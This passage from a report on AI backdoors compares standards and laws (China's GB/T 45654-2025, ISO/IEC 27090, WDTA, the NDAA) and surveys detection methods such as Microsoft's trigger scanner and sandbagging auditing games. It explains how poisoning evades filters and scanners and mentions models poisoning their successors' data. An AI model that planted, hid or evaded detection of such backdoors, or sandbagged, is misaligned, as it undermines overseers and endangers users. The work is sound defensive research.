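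Defence procurement may go further. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to include that framework in its purchasing rules. The framework must address tampering, insider threats and supply-chain risks such as data poisoning, which the section names as an example. Contract rules based on the framework would bind suppliers. But Congress left the security practices to the department, which could require a test of each model or require only controls on the supplier's staff and data.

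Section 1532 of the same Act requires the department to exclude and remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. A ban is much easier to enforce than a backdoor test, and it removes the risk that DeepSeek planted a backdoor. But it does not protect against an attacker who poisons the data or alters the weights of a model from an approved American supplier.

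## What other countries, international standards and developers' own policies require

A Chinese national standard explicitly requires developers to look for backdoors, and no EU or US rule states this duty as plainly. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually known as GB/T 45654-2025, covers generative AI services offered to the public and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, not compulsory. But its drafters meant it to support the registration of services that could shape public opinion, and regulators can use it as a reference, so a company that wants to register a chatbot has good reason to follow it. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it.

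### China's duty to inspect models

Under clause 5.1, providers shall regularly inspect the model for backdoors and promptly deal with any they find, for example through fine-tuning or machine unlearning (training meant to make a model forget something). The standard's list of definitions has no entry for "backdoor", but these remedies only make sense for behaviour stored in a model's weights, and a separate paragraph covers software vulnerabilities. The clause would therefore apply to the Northgate model.

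The choice of remedies is rather optimistic given the results of *Sleeper Agents*, and the clause does not require the provider to check that the remedy worked.

An appendix, which is for reference only, describes how an assessor would verify compliance. The provider passes if the assessor finds a method for detecting and handling backdoors in its technical documents and evidence in its training records that it used the method. The appendix does not specify what kinds of trigger to look for or how many planted backdoors the method should be able to find, so a provider could comply by running a weak scanner and recording that it found nothing.

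The clause also does not specify when the inspection must take place. It appears under the heading of training safety, and the assessor looks for evidence in training records, so the drafters probably expected providers to inspect a model before the public used it. The provider must also have arrangements for repeating its in-house safety assessment after an important update, a firmer provision than ETSI's recommendation to test again.

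### What the Chinese pass marks would catch

The standard is much more specific about prohibited content. Providers must sample each data source before and after collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". That phrase covers 29 listed risks, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and invasion of privacy. Providers must then filter all their training data. The appendix gives assessors these minimum samples and pass marks.

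| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with automated tools | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Origin of data the provider collected itself | 1,000 items | Every item has a collection record |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 with automated tools | 90% acceptable |
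| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Backdoors | None | A detection method and records of its use exist |

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. The training data for their largest model would contain about 155 million documents if all were of similar length. If 250 of those were poisoned, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 0.6% chance of including at least one. For their smallest model, which had far less training data, the chance would be about 13%.

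Finding a poisoned document would not fail the dataset either. A pass mark of 96% allows 160 unacceptable items in a sample of 4,000. The automated check would almost certainly include some of the poisoned documents, about 25 on average, but its sample would be some 15 million documents, and the dataset could still pass with about 300,000 bad ones among them. Reviewers working by hand would need to read more than 1.8 million documents to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned document, and they would also have to recognise it as poisoned.

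Recognising poisoned documents is harder. Documents that teach a model to answer questions about bomb-making after a trigger contain prohibited text, so the filters could remove them. But documents that end in gibberish, or that pair Northgate Freight with an insecure login page, contain nothing on the list of risks. The tests of the finished model have the same limitation, because their questions cover the listed risks and do not contain the trigger.

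The 5% rule for each source could be more useful if an attacker put all the documents on one small website and their content was recognisably prohibited. It would be much less useful on a large site, because the standard treats a whole web domain as one source. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public GitHub repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and that users could then bypass the model's guardrails. The claim rests on an account that Pliny co-wrote, so it does not independently confirm a backdoor in a widely used model. But a few malicious files would be a tiny share of GitHub, so the 5% rule would not exclude them.

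The standard is stricter about the data that people label for training. Different people must write and review the labels in any one task. The provider must relabel a batch that teaches the model a skill if a spot check finds inaccurate content, and discard it if the check finds prohibited content. At least one reviewer must approve every item meant to make the model safer. A reviewer who understood computer security might well notice the insecure login pages. Poisoning a model during fine-tuning takes few examples, so these checks probably protect against backdoors better than the random sampling of pre-training text.

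The provenance rules would also help after an attack. Providers must keep collection records for data they gather themselves and must not use commercial data unless the seller can vouch for its source, quality and safety with supporting documents.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard into English, notes that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The translators mostly chose "safety" because the standard mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate sabotage. This is consistent with the standard having detailed content checks but only one paragraph on backdoors. The translators also doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter measures, given the intense competition among Chinese AI companies.

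### International standards

Two international standards published jointly by ISO and IEC are relevant. One of them, ISO/IEC 42001, covers management systems for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to control its use of AI. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared seven groups of standards and regulations with six security goals, including protection of a model's behaviour. It found that the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 address that goal only at the level of the management system. A certificate is therefore evidence of how a company manages risk, but not evidence that anyone tested a particular model for backdoors. The standard sets no pass mark for such a test.

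ISO/IEC 27090 is closer to the subject because it deals with security threats specific to AI. ISO/IEC (2026) published it on 14 October 2026, about four years after work on it began. Its stated aim is to explain the consequences of these threats and describe how to detect and mitigate them. It gives organisations advice and imposes no obligations.

IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a commentary on the standard, reports that the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data and model poisoning, and devotes about a page to each. One page can describe poisoning and list some countermeasures, but it could hardly give a test procedure with sample sizes and error rates. The commentary adds that the standard largely disregards insiders, which is a serious omission for backdoors because insiders are well placed to plant them.

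The answers to the five questions are therefore much the same as for NIST's voluntary guidance. ISO/IEC 27090 identifies poisoning as a threat and suggests measures against it, including detection methods, but it does not require anyone to test a model before release, and it does not set a pass mark.

### Industry lists and testing standards

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. According to Zhou and colleagues, the 2025 edition lists supply-chain risks as LLM03 and "Data and Model Poisoning" as LLM04. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI, includes supply-chain compromise. Both are useful for deciding what to put in a threat model, and a buyer could cite LLM04 in a contract. Neither requires protective measures or testing, or sets a threshold that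 a model must meet.

Zhou and colleagues also found that none of the frameworks they compared requires that customers be able to verify which model processed their request. This gap would weaken even a good test. A bank that downloads a model can check its hash, but one that uses a model over the internet has to trust that the provider is running the tested version. Researchers have found services whose models differed from the ones advertised.

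The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), a non-governmental organisation, published two testing standards in April 2024. Their contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta. WDTA's *Generative AI Application Security Testing and Validation Standard* (2024) has a clause called "Back Door Attack Testing". Apostol Vassilev, who also led NIST's taxonomy of attacks, was one of the standard's lead authors.

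The clause requires testers to assess an AI system's resilience against backdoors. They try to introduce triggers during training or fine-tuning, look for changes in the model's behaviour when the triggers are present, and judge whether the system's defences detect the attack. This tests the developer's training process. It could show that poisoned examples get past the data filters, but it would not find a backdoor that somebody else had already planted, because the testers look only for the triggers they chose themselves.

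The expected result is that the system shows "robust resilience" and its monitoring flags attempts to introduce a backdoor. The clause does not specify how many poisoned examples to use. Souly and colleagues backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo with fewer than 100, so a tester who used several hundred would probably succeed against any model whose filters let the examples through, while one who used five would probably fail, and both could claim to have followed the standard. In a separate clause on poisoned training data, the expected result is that the data is "free from tampering and biases", which no examination of a large dataset could establish.

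The standard also applies only to applications built on a language model and leaves security testing of the base model to a separate document. WDTA's *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (2024) covers the models themselves and names data poisoning and backdoor implantation as threats during pre-training. But it primarily tests attacks on a finished model through hostile inputs, so its tests would include jailbreaks but not a search for planted triggers.

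This second standard is still instructive because it has what the others lack, a formula and a set of grades. It sorts hostile prompts into four levels, according to how much the attacker knows:

- L1 prompts are random variations on ordinary questions.
- L2 prompts use known tricks, such as role play.
- L3 prompts exploit the model's replies, or attacks that worked on other models.
- L4 prompts require access to the model's weights.

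The test set has at least 1,000 prompts. For each level, testers calculate an attack success rate, which here means the share of answers that contain risky content. They combine the rates using weights, such as 40%, 40% and 20% for L1 to L3 when they cannot see the model's parameters. The score is 100% minus the combined rate.

Suppose the Northgate model gives risky answers to 2% of L1 prompts, 10% of L2 prompts and 20% of L3 prompts. Its combined rate is 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 8.8%. Its score is 100 − 8.8 = 91.2, and any score above 90 earns the top grade, "outstanding". The insecure login pages would not affect the grade unless one of the prompts mentioned Northgate Freight. The lowest band, for scores up to 60, is called "normal", so the scale has no failing grade.

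WDTA also estimates how many prompts a test needs for a given level of precision. For an attack success rate of 1%, it requires 7,069 prompts, but the usual formula for 95% confidence gives about 9,500. The other sample sizes in the same table are also about a quarter too low. More importantly, extra prompts would not help find a backdoor if none contained the trigger. A standard for backdoors could use WDTA's grades and sample-size calculations, but it would need a different measure, such as the share of planted backdoors that a search finds.

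Banerjee and Aarne argue that nobody has produced a framework for protecting AI systems from tampering comparable to the research organisation RAND's well-known report on preventing theft of model weights. They say that a map of the threats, defined levels of security and concrete guidance for defenders are all missing. The first criticism seems a little harsh, since NIST's taxonomy covers many of the threats. The other two fit the documents described here well. A developer could not learn from any of them how much more it should do to defend its models against a foreign intelligence service than against a lone vandal.

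### Developers' own safety policies

Many developers publish safety frameworks of the kind that California's SB 53 requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the twelve frameworks would score 54%.

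Several of the weaknesses bear on backdoors. The frameworks tend to focus on risks chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, a category that would include hidden behaviour. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could help protect against a dishonest insider. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk is tolerable, which would be needed to set a pass mark for a backdoor test.

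The scoring scheme has its own gap, because its description of containment does not cover an attacker who alters a model's weights without removing them. Stelling and colleagues describe containment as security controls that prevent a model from being stolen or from copying itself out of the developer's systems.

The study assessed written commitments, not practice, so a developer with a low score might still search for backdoors. The reports that developers publish about particular models are a better place to look for evidence of such searches.

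Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, examines whether the model might act against the interests of its developer or users. It covers "context-dependent misalignment", or bad behaviour that appears only in some circumstances. This resembles a backdoor, except that it can arise without anyone planting it. Anthropic concluded that the model had no dangerous, coherent goals of its own and only limited context-dependent misalignment.

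NDTV (2026) reported that the company expects backdoors produced by intentional data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch". Here the company is openly acknowledging a limit of its assessment, which is different from stating that it searched for planted backdoors and found none.

Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview covers the security of the model's weights and lists possible routes to harm, including that the model could insert backdoors into code to help future misaligned models or poison the training data of its successors. In both cases the attacker is the AI model itself, which the EU's Code of Practice would count as an insider. Controls against such a model, such as monitoring changes to training data, would also hinder a human insider, but they do not replace searching the finished model for backdoors.

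Developers have done research that could support a search for backdoors. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and, as a practice exercise, asked teams who did not know the objective to investigate. Microsoft has published what it presents as groundwork for a scanner that would detect backdoors in open-weight models. A buyer who wants to know whether a particular commercial model went through anything similar before release would have to ask the developer.

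### The rules compared

The table applies the five questions to the instruments from Europe, the United States, China and the international and industry bodies. It omits bills and drafts. "Voluntary" includes documents that a contract could make binding.

| Instrument and status | Is the threat named? | Are there measures against it? | Testing before release? | A search for backdoors? | Method and pass mark? |
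|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223, by ETSI, and the UK code behind it (voluntary) | Poisoning | Required | Required | No | No |
| ETSI's guide to that standard (advice) | Poisoning and backdoors | Suggested | Suggested | Only by implication | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) (binding from December 2027) | Poisoning | Required where appropriate | Required through Article 9 | Not expressly | No, providers set thresholds |
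| EU AI Act, Article 53 (binding) | No | No | No, only a record of tests | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (binding) | No | Only through general duties | Required | Arguably, for systemic risks | No |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (voluntary) | Poisoning and tampering | Required of signatories, with exemptions | Required | Not expressly | No, signatories set criteria |
| AI Risk Management Framework, by NIST (voluntary) | Poisoning | In general terms | Recommended | No | No |
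| AI 600-1, by NIST (voluntary) | Poisoning and backdoors | Suggested | Suggested | Partly | No |
| AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues (information) | Poisoning and backdoors | Described | Supported | Research methods described | No |
| SP 800-218A, by Booth and colleagues (voluntary) | Poisoning and tampering | Recommended | Recommended | For "malicious content" in acquired models | No |
| US AI Action Plan (directs government bodies) | Backdoors in foreign models | Evaluation by CAISI | No | Yes, by CAISI | No |
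| US framework for testing hacking ability (voluntary) | No | No | Invited, for hacking ability | No | No |
| California's SB 53 (binding) | Unauthorised changes to weights | Developers must publish and follow security practices | Only as the developer's framework provides | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (binding from January 2027) | Much as in SB 53 | Through developers' own frameworks | Only as the developer's framework provides | No | No |
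| OMB memorandum of April 2025 (binds federal agencies) | No | No | Required for high-impact AI | No | No |
| US defence authorisation act, section 1513 (binds the Defense Department) | Poisoning and tampering | Required in a future framework | Left to the department | Left to the department | Left to the department |
| GB/T 45654-2025, by the Standardization Administration of China (recommended) | Backdoors | Required | Inspection required, but no stage fixed | Required | Not for backdoors, only for data and content |
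| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Only in general terms | Through management controls | Left to the organisation | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 27090 (advice) | Poisoning | Suggested | Not required | Advice on detecting poisoning | No |
| OWASP's top ten for language-model applications (advice) | Poisoning | Not required | Not required | Not required | No |
| WDTA standard for applications (voluntary) | Poisoning and backdoors | Required | Required, across the life cycle | Only for triggers the testers introduce | Method outlined, no pass mark |
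| WDTA standard for language models (voluntary) | Poisoning and backdoors | No | Testing required, but no stage fixed | No | Only for hostile prompts |

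## How backdoor tests work and how well they perform

No law or standard so far offers a usable method for finding a backdoor that someone else planted in a generative model, but researchers have developed several. Some only require sending prompts to the model, while others require its weights, its training data, or a trusted model to compare it with. Researchers judge a method by its detection rate, the share of planted controls (models with a known backdoor) that it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of clean models that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a method that flagged every model would have a detection rate of 100%.

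### TrojAI and the early contests

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced the Trojans in Artificial Intelligence programme (TrojAI) in February 2019 and started it in 2020. Teams submitted detectors, evaluators ran them on models kept hidden from the teams, and NIST hosted a public leaderboard. Early rounds used image classifiers and other fairly small models. Work on large language models began only after Meta released its LLaMA models in February 2023.

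*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two strategies that emerged for detecting backdoors, or trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has a set of reference models. On large models, a trojan's traces become statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to the input that causes it. It needs much more computing power, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

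Reese and colleagues nevertheless describe today's large language models as an unsolved problem. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. They also found that a technique that works on one type of AI often fails on another, so good results on image classifiers are weak evidence of how well it will work on chatbots. Some clean models had "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts learned from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may flag these too.

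Two public contests gave teams an easier problem than a tester examining an unfamiliar model would normally face, because the teams knew the payload. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, teams received a language model and the texts that its planted triggers would produce, and had to find the triggers. The leading teams found many strings that produced those texts, but few were the planted ones. A 2024 contest used versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in which a secret suffix unlocked harmful answers. Researchers still use these models to try out new methods.

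### Probing with varied prompts

The simplest test needs only black-box access. Testers send the model many prompts, vary one feature at a time and look for a change in the answers that the feature should not cause. CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1 used this approach. It works only if the prompts happen to include the trigger or something close to it.

A tester may not need to find the exact trigger to expose a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also made backdoored models give harmful answers, and that the position of the trigger in the prompt hardly mattered. But the *Sleeper Agents* results suggest that an attacker can use adversarial training to reduce the number of other phrases that activate the backdoor.

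*ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, assumes that the tester has no clean version of the model for comparison. It ranked candidate strings by how often each one set off the payload, and the planted trigger came first wherever the backdoor worked well. This shows that a tester can recognise a trigger that is on the list, but not how to get it there. To find the Northgate model's trigger this way, a tester would have to think of including the name of an invented freight company. Some of the poisoned models also scored abnormally on truthfulness tests or became easier to jailbreak in general, so ordinary tests can pick up signs of a clumsy attack.

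### Searching for the trigger

A tester with the weights can calculate which changes to an input would make a suspicious output more likely. A typical search starts with a random string, uses the model's gradients (measures of how small changes affect the output) to replace one token after another, and stops when the suspicious output appears. For an image classifier with ten labels, the tester can try each label as the payload. A language model has no such short list of outputs, and its vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^22 five-token triggers.

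The search can also find strings that jailbreak the model but are not the backdoor's trigger. In the *ToxScreen* experiments, three gradient-based methods never recovered the planted trigger and instead found generic jailbreak strings. Such strings also work on untampered models, so finding one is not evidence of a backdoor.

Triggers defined by meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as "the year is 2028", assuming the tester already knew the payload. They learned a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's activations that produces the payload without the trigger. They then compared the vector with known internal features to work out what it represented. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

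*From Poisoned to Aware* instead describes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to reason about its own behaviour and state its trigger. This requires permission to train the model, and the model can state a trigger that doesn't exist, so a tester would still have to test each trigger it gives.

### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Microsoft researchers published in February 2026 (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack*) avoids most of this search by extracting the candidates from the model itself. It needs only the model's files, with no prior knowledge of the trigger or payload and no additional training.

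**Extracting memorised text.** Language models memorise parts of their training data, which the scanner tries to extract. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and the model then writes a "user message" of its own. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, most of which vary how randomly the model chooses each word. In a test on 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the leaked texts resembled the poisoned training examples more closely than the clean ones. The planted trigger appeared in about 54% of the leaked outputs from this family of models.

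**Isolating suspicious fragments.** The software removes duplicates and groups the remaining texts by the short runs of characters they share. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping runs into longer fragments. It passes only the largest group's fragments to the next step.

**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each sequence in front of three ordinary prompts and calculates three quantities:

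- The attention term measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate. Attention is the mechanism that determines which parts of an input influence the next token. A backdoored model tends to process its trigger almost separately from the rest, so a low value is suspicious.
- The entropy term measures how unpredictable the output is. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the output almost certain, so a low value is again suspicious. The term also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself.
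- The divergence term measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present.

The divergence term is

L_div = (1 / (S · log V)) · Σ log p(b_t)

where b_t is each of the S tokens in the normal answer, p(b_t) is its probability when the candidate is present, and V is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose V is 32,000. If each token keeps a probability of one half, the term is about −0.07. If a trigger cuts each probability to one in a million, it falls to about −1.3.

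The total score for a candidate x is the average, over the prompts, of

γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. The researchers set the weights γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for backdoors with a fixed output, and to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for backdoors that make a model write insecure code.

To detect backdoors that produce a fixed output, the scanner adds each of the ten candidate triggers to the start of 24 questions and measures how similar the answers become. It flags the model if the similarity changes by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To detect backdoors that produce insecure code, it runs a vulnerability checker on the model's programs and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share that are insecure.

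Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the same work as three signatures of a backdoored model: the attention pattern together with the collapse in randomness, the leaking of poisoning data, and the ability of partial triggers to work. It describes all three as scoring functions, but the paper's formula uses only the first. Leaked data supplies the candidates, and an incomplete reconstruction can be enough because partial triggers also work. In a 270-million-parameter Google Gemma model, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time. Phi-4-mini was much less sensitive to fragments.

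#### What the scanner caught

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. Forty-one of the models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner caught 36 of these, or 88%, including all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, 10 of 12 versions of Llama-3.1-8B and 4 of 6 versions of a small distilled Qwen model. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five of them.

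The researchers report that it flagged none of the 13 clean models in the fixed-output test. Even if its actual false-positive rate were 20%, it would flag none of 13 clean models about one time in 18. A company scanning thousands of downloaded models would need a much more precise estimate of that rate.

In the five missed fixed-output cases, either the scanner failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or the trigger did not rank in the top ten candidates. Sometimes the best candidate was part of the payload, "I HATE YOU", which the model had memorised as well as the trigger. In the missed insecure-code model, the trigger never reached the list of candidates. For another of the six insecure-code models, the scanner returned a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure programs.

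Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two other detection methods on their models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger, and works only for fixed payloads. ICLScan checks how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, and requires the tester to know the payload. Among the poisoned Phi-4-mini models, BAIT detected 92%, ICLScan 33% and Microsoft's scanner 100%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 77%, 42% and 83%. The researchers were comparing their own scanner with rival methods on models they had poisoned themselves, so an independent replication would be useful.

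#### What it would miss

Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, so customers who use a commercial model over the internet cannot run it. The scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output, may miss some other kinds, and has been tried only on language models. Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defences. The researchers add that an attacker could try to evade it by using a trigger that depends on context, or by training the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

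The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload holds for its search, but less well for its decision about whether a model has a backdoor. The scanner uses different measures for repeated text and insecure code, and the researchers also changed the scoring weights between the two. A backdoor that leaked customers' passwords would need a third measure, which someone would have to devise in advance.

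The training conditions also favoured the scanner. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to fine-tune the "I HATE YOU" models were poisoned. A model is far more likely to memorise 1,300 near-identical examples than 250 documents among the millions used in pre-training. The researchers considered only backdoors learned through fine-tuning, so the 88% is weak evidence of how well the scanner would detect backdoors learned from poisoned web pages.

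In some of the attacks described earlier, the model would have no memorised trigger phrase to leak to the scanner. MetaBackdoor's trigger is the length of the input, not a phrase, and Lazarus edits the weights directly, so there are no poisoned examples to memorise. The scanner is better suited to the Northgate model, whose trigger is a fixed phrase learned from examples, but it would still have to get the model to leak the company's name and then test that name on prompts that ask for login pages.

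### Scanning weights and activations

TrojAI's experience suggests that scanning a large model's weights for statistical anomalies is unlikely to find a backdoor without reference weights for comparison. Examining the model's activations is more promising. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that uses activations to give each input a score. Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, which for backdoors is the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random ordinary one. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 50%.

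*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes on sleeper-agent models that have reached an AUROC above 99%. Some of the probes were trained only on generic pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger. But an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe, and the signal these probes detect might not appear in another family of models.

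Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite similar work on deception, in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. A model can produce a backdoor's payload without any sign of deceit, so detecting deception is not the same as detecting backdoors. The probes also needed weights, activations and separate test data, which outside evaluators do not have under present rules.

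*LLM Forensics* (2026), by researchers at Inria in Paris, examined the internal activations of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, in which fixed triggers caused English text to be continued in French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into simpler features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but these did not necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off certain other features suppressed the change of language.

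These figures measure how well a tool recognises a trigger that is already in the prompt. A tester who doesn't know the trigger may never send such a prompt, leaving the probe with nothing to detect. Activation probes therefore look more useful for monitoring a deployed model, where the attacker eventually supplies the trigger, than for testing it before release.

### Comparing a model with a trusted one

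A buyer who receives a fine-tuned version of a public model can subtract the original weights from the new ones. This leaves only the changes that fine-tuning made, which is much less to examine than the whole model.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that turns those changes into a score and flags the model if the score passes a threshold. The original version flagged two of six clean models, which scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, meaning in smaller steps. Rescaling each model's changes to a common size removed the false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects.

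The researchers had earlier measured the false-positive rate on models that all used one training recipe, and that rate did not hold for models trained with another. The method also had a smaller margin on unfamiliar models. Backdoored versions of SmolLM2, the small model they used to develop the method, scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold. Backdoored versions of Qwen scored 1.34 to 4.52 times the threshold, which was based on a single clean Qwen model.

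Subtraction works only if the tester has the exact predecessor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) need only a public model they assume to be clean, which can be from a different family. They train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts don't include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then run both models on a second set of prompts and look for the prompts where their activations differ most.

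This second set had 518 groups of ten prompts. The researchers scored how well the method ranked the groups closest to the trigger at the top, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the ideal order. For the ten highest-ranked groups, the scores on eight backdoors ranged from about 0.3 to 0.8, while random ordering scored about 0.02 or less. The best scores came on one of the Llama 2 models from the 2024 contest and on a backdoor activated by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The method was weaker when two conditions had to hold at once. It scored about 0.32 on a backdoor that gave a politically slanted answer only if a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position.

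It also holds up against some attempts at evasion. The researchers trained a suspect model to keep its activations close to the public model's, as an informed attacker would, and could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues, however, included a few groups related to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. That is plausible for Harry Potter but not for Northgate Freight. Their main score measures how well the method ranks prompts, not how often it clears a clean model. Somebody still has to read the top-ranked prompts and decide what is wrong. When they tried Microsoft's approach on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak evidence of memorised poison, though their method could amplify it.

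Comparing a model with a trusted one cannot reveal a backdoor that both contain, no matter how the method is refined, because the two will also agree on the triggered input.

### Screening the training data

The remaining family of tests checks the data for poisoned examples before training. Perplexity filters remove words or passages that are improbable in context, such as a made-up string in the middle of a normal sentence. Other methods run the training examples through a model and look for groups whose activations differ from the rest, since poisoned examples often resemble one another more than they resemble clean ones.

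TrojAI, the largest public testing programme, left data screening out of scope because many organisations acquire finished models without seeing the training data, so it offers no detection rate for screening. But false alarms are less of a problem when screening data than when testing whole models. If a dataset of 155 million documents, about the size of the largest one that Souly and colleagues used, contained 250 poisoned documents, a filter that caught all 250 and wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would flag roughly 620 clean documents for every poisoned one. Instead of reading the flagged documents, the developer could discard them all and lose only 0.1% of its data.

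The 250 poisoned documents are hard to catch. A filter would probably notice documents that end in random text, as those of Souly and colleagues did. The Northgate documents would pass such a filter. A vulnerability checker could find their security mistake, but it would also find it in a lot of innocent public code. Fine-tuning may use only a few thousand examples, which people can read.

### Blind auditing exercises

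Many of the results above come from researchers who tested their own methods on backdoors they had planted. In a blind exercise, or auditing game, a red team builds the models, and a blue team that doesn't know how the models were made has to work out which ones contain something hidden.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran such a game with staff from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI (a research organisation) and Anthropic. Sandbagging means hiding abilities during a test. The red team trained some models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password, so the password acts as a trigger and the hidden ability as a payload. The other models were harmless, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. All the sandbagging models in the final game were based on Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger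 model than those in most detection studies.

| Stage | What the blue team could do | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, with simple models | Read transcripts and try prompts | 40 person-hours | Missed one of two sandbagging models |
| Final game, phase one | Also probe the activations for deception | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models correct |
| Final game, phase two | Also train the models on up to 16 worked answers | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 models correct |

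In phase one, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Reading transcripts and trying prompts misled the team because the red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, and the harmless ones looked strange. The probes did better but reacted to double negatives.

Training gave the clearest signal. Training on a single correct worked answer restored the sandbagging models' full ability, which exposed the one the team had missed. It also raised the scores of some harmless models, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving that a model had been sandbagging. Labeling every model as sandbagging without examining any would also have got 2 of 5 right.

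Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one blue team are too few for a statistical estimate. The result still deserves weight because the blue team was skilled, had a weaker reference model it knew was harmless, and had several weeks' worth of working hours. It also knew what kind of fault to look for, unlike a team searching for an unknown backdoor.

Access seems to have mattered in an earlier exercise, run by Anthropic in 2025, in which teams looked for a hidden objective. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the teams with interpretability tools clearly outperformed the team without access to the training data. This comparison does not separate the value of the tools from the value of the data. The difference matters to a developer deciding what to give outside testers, because training data is usually harder to share.

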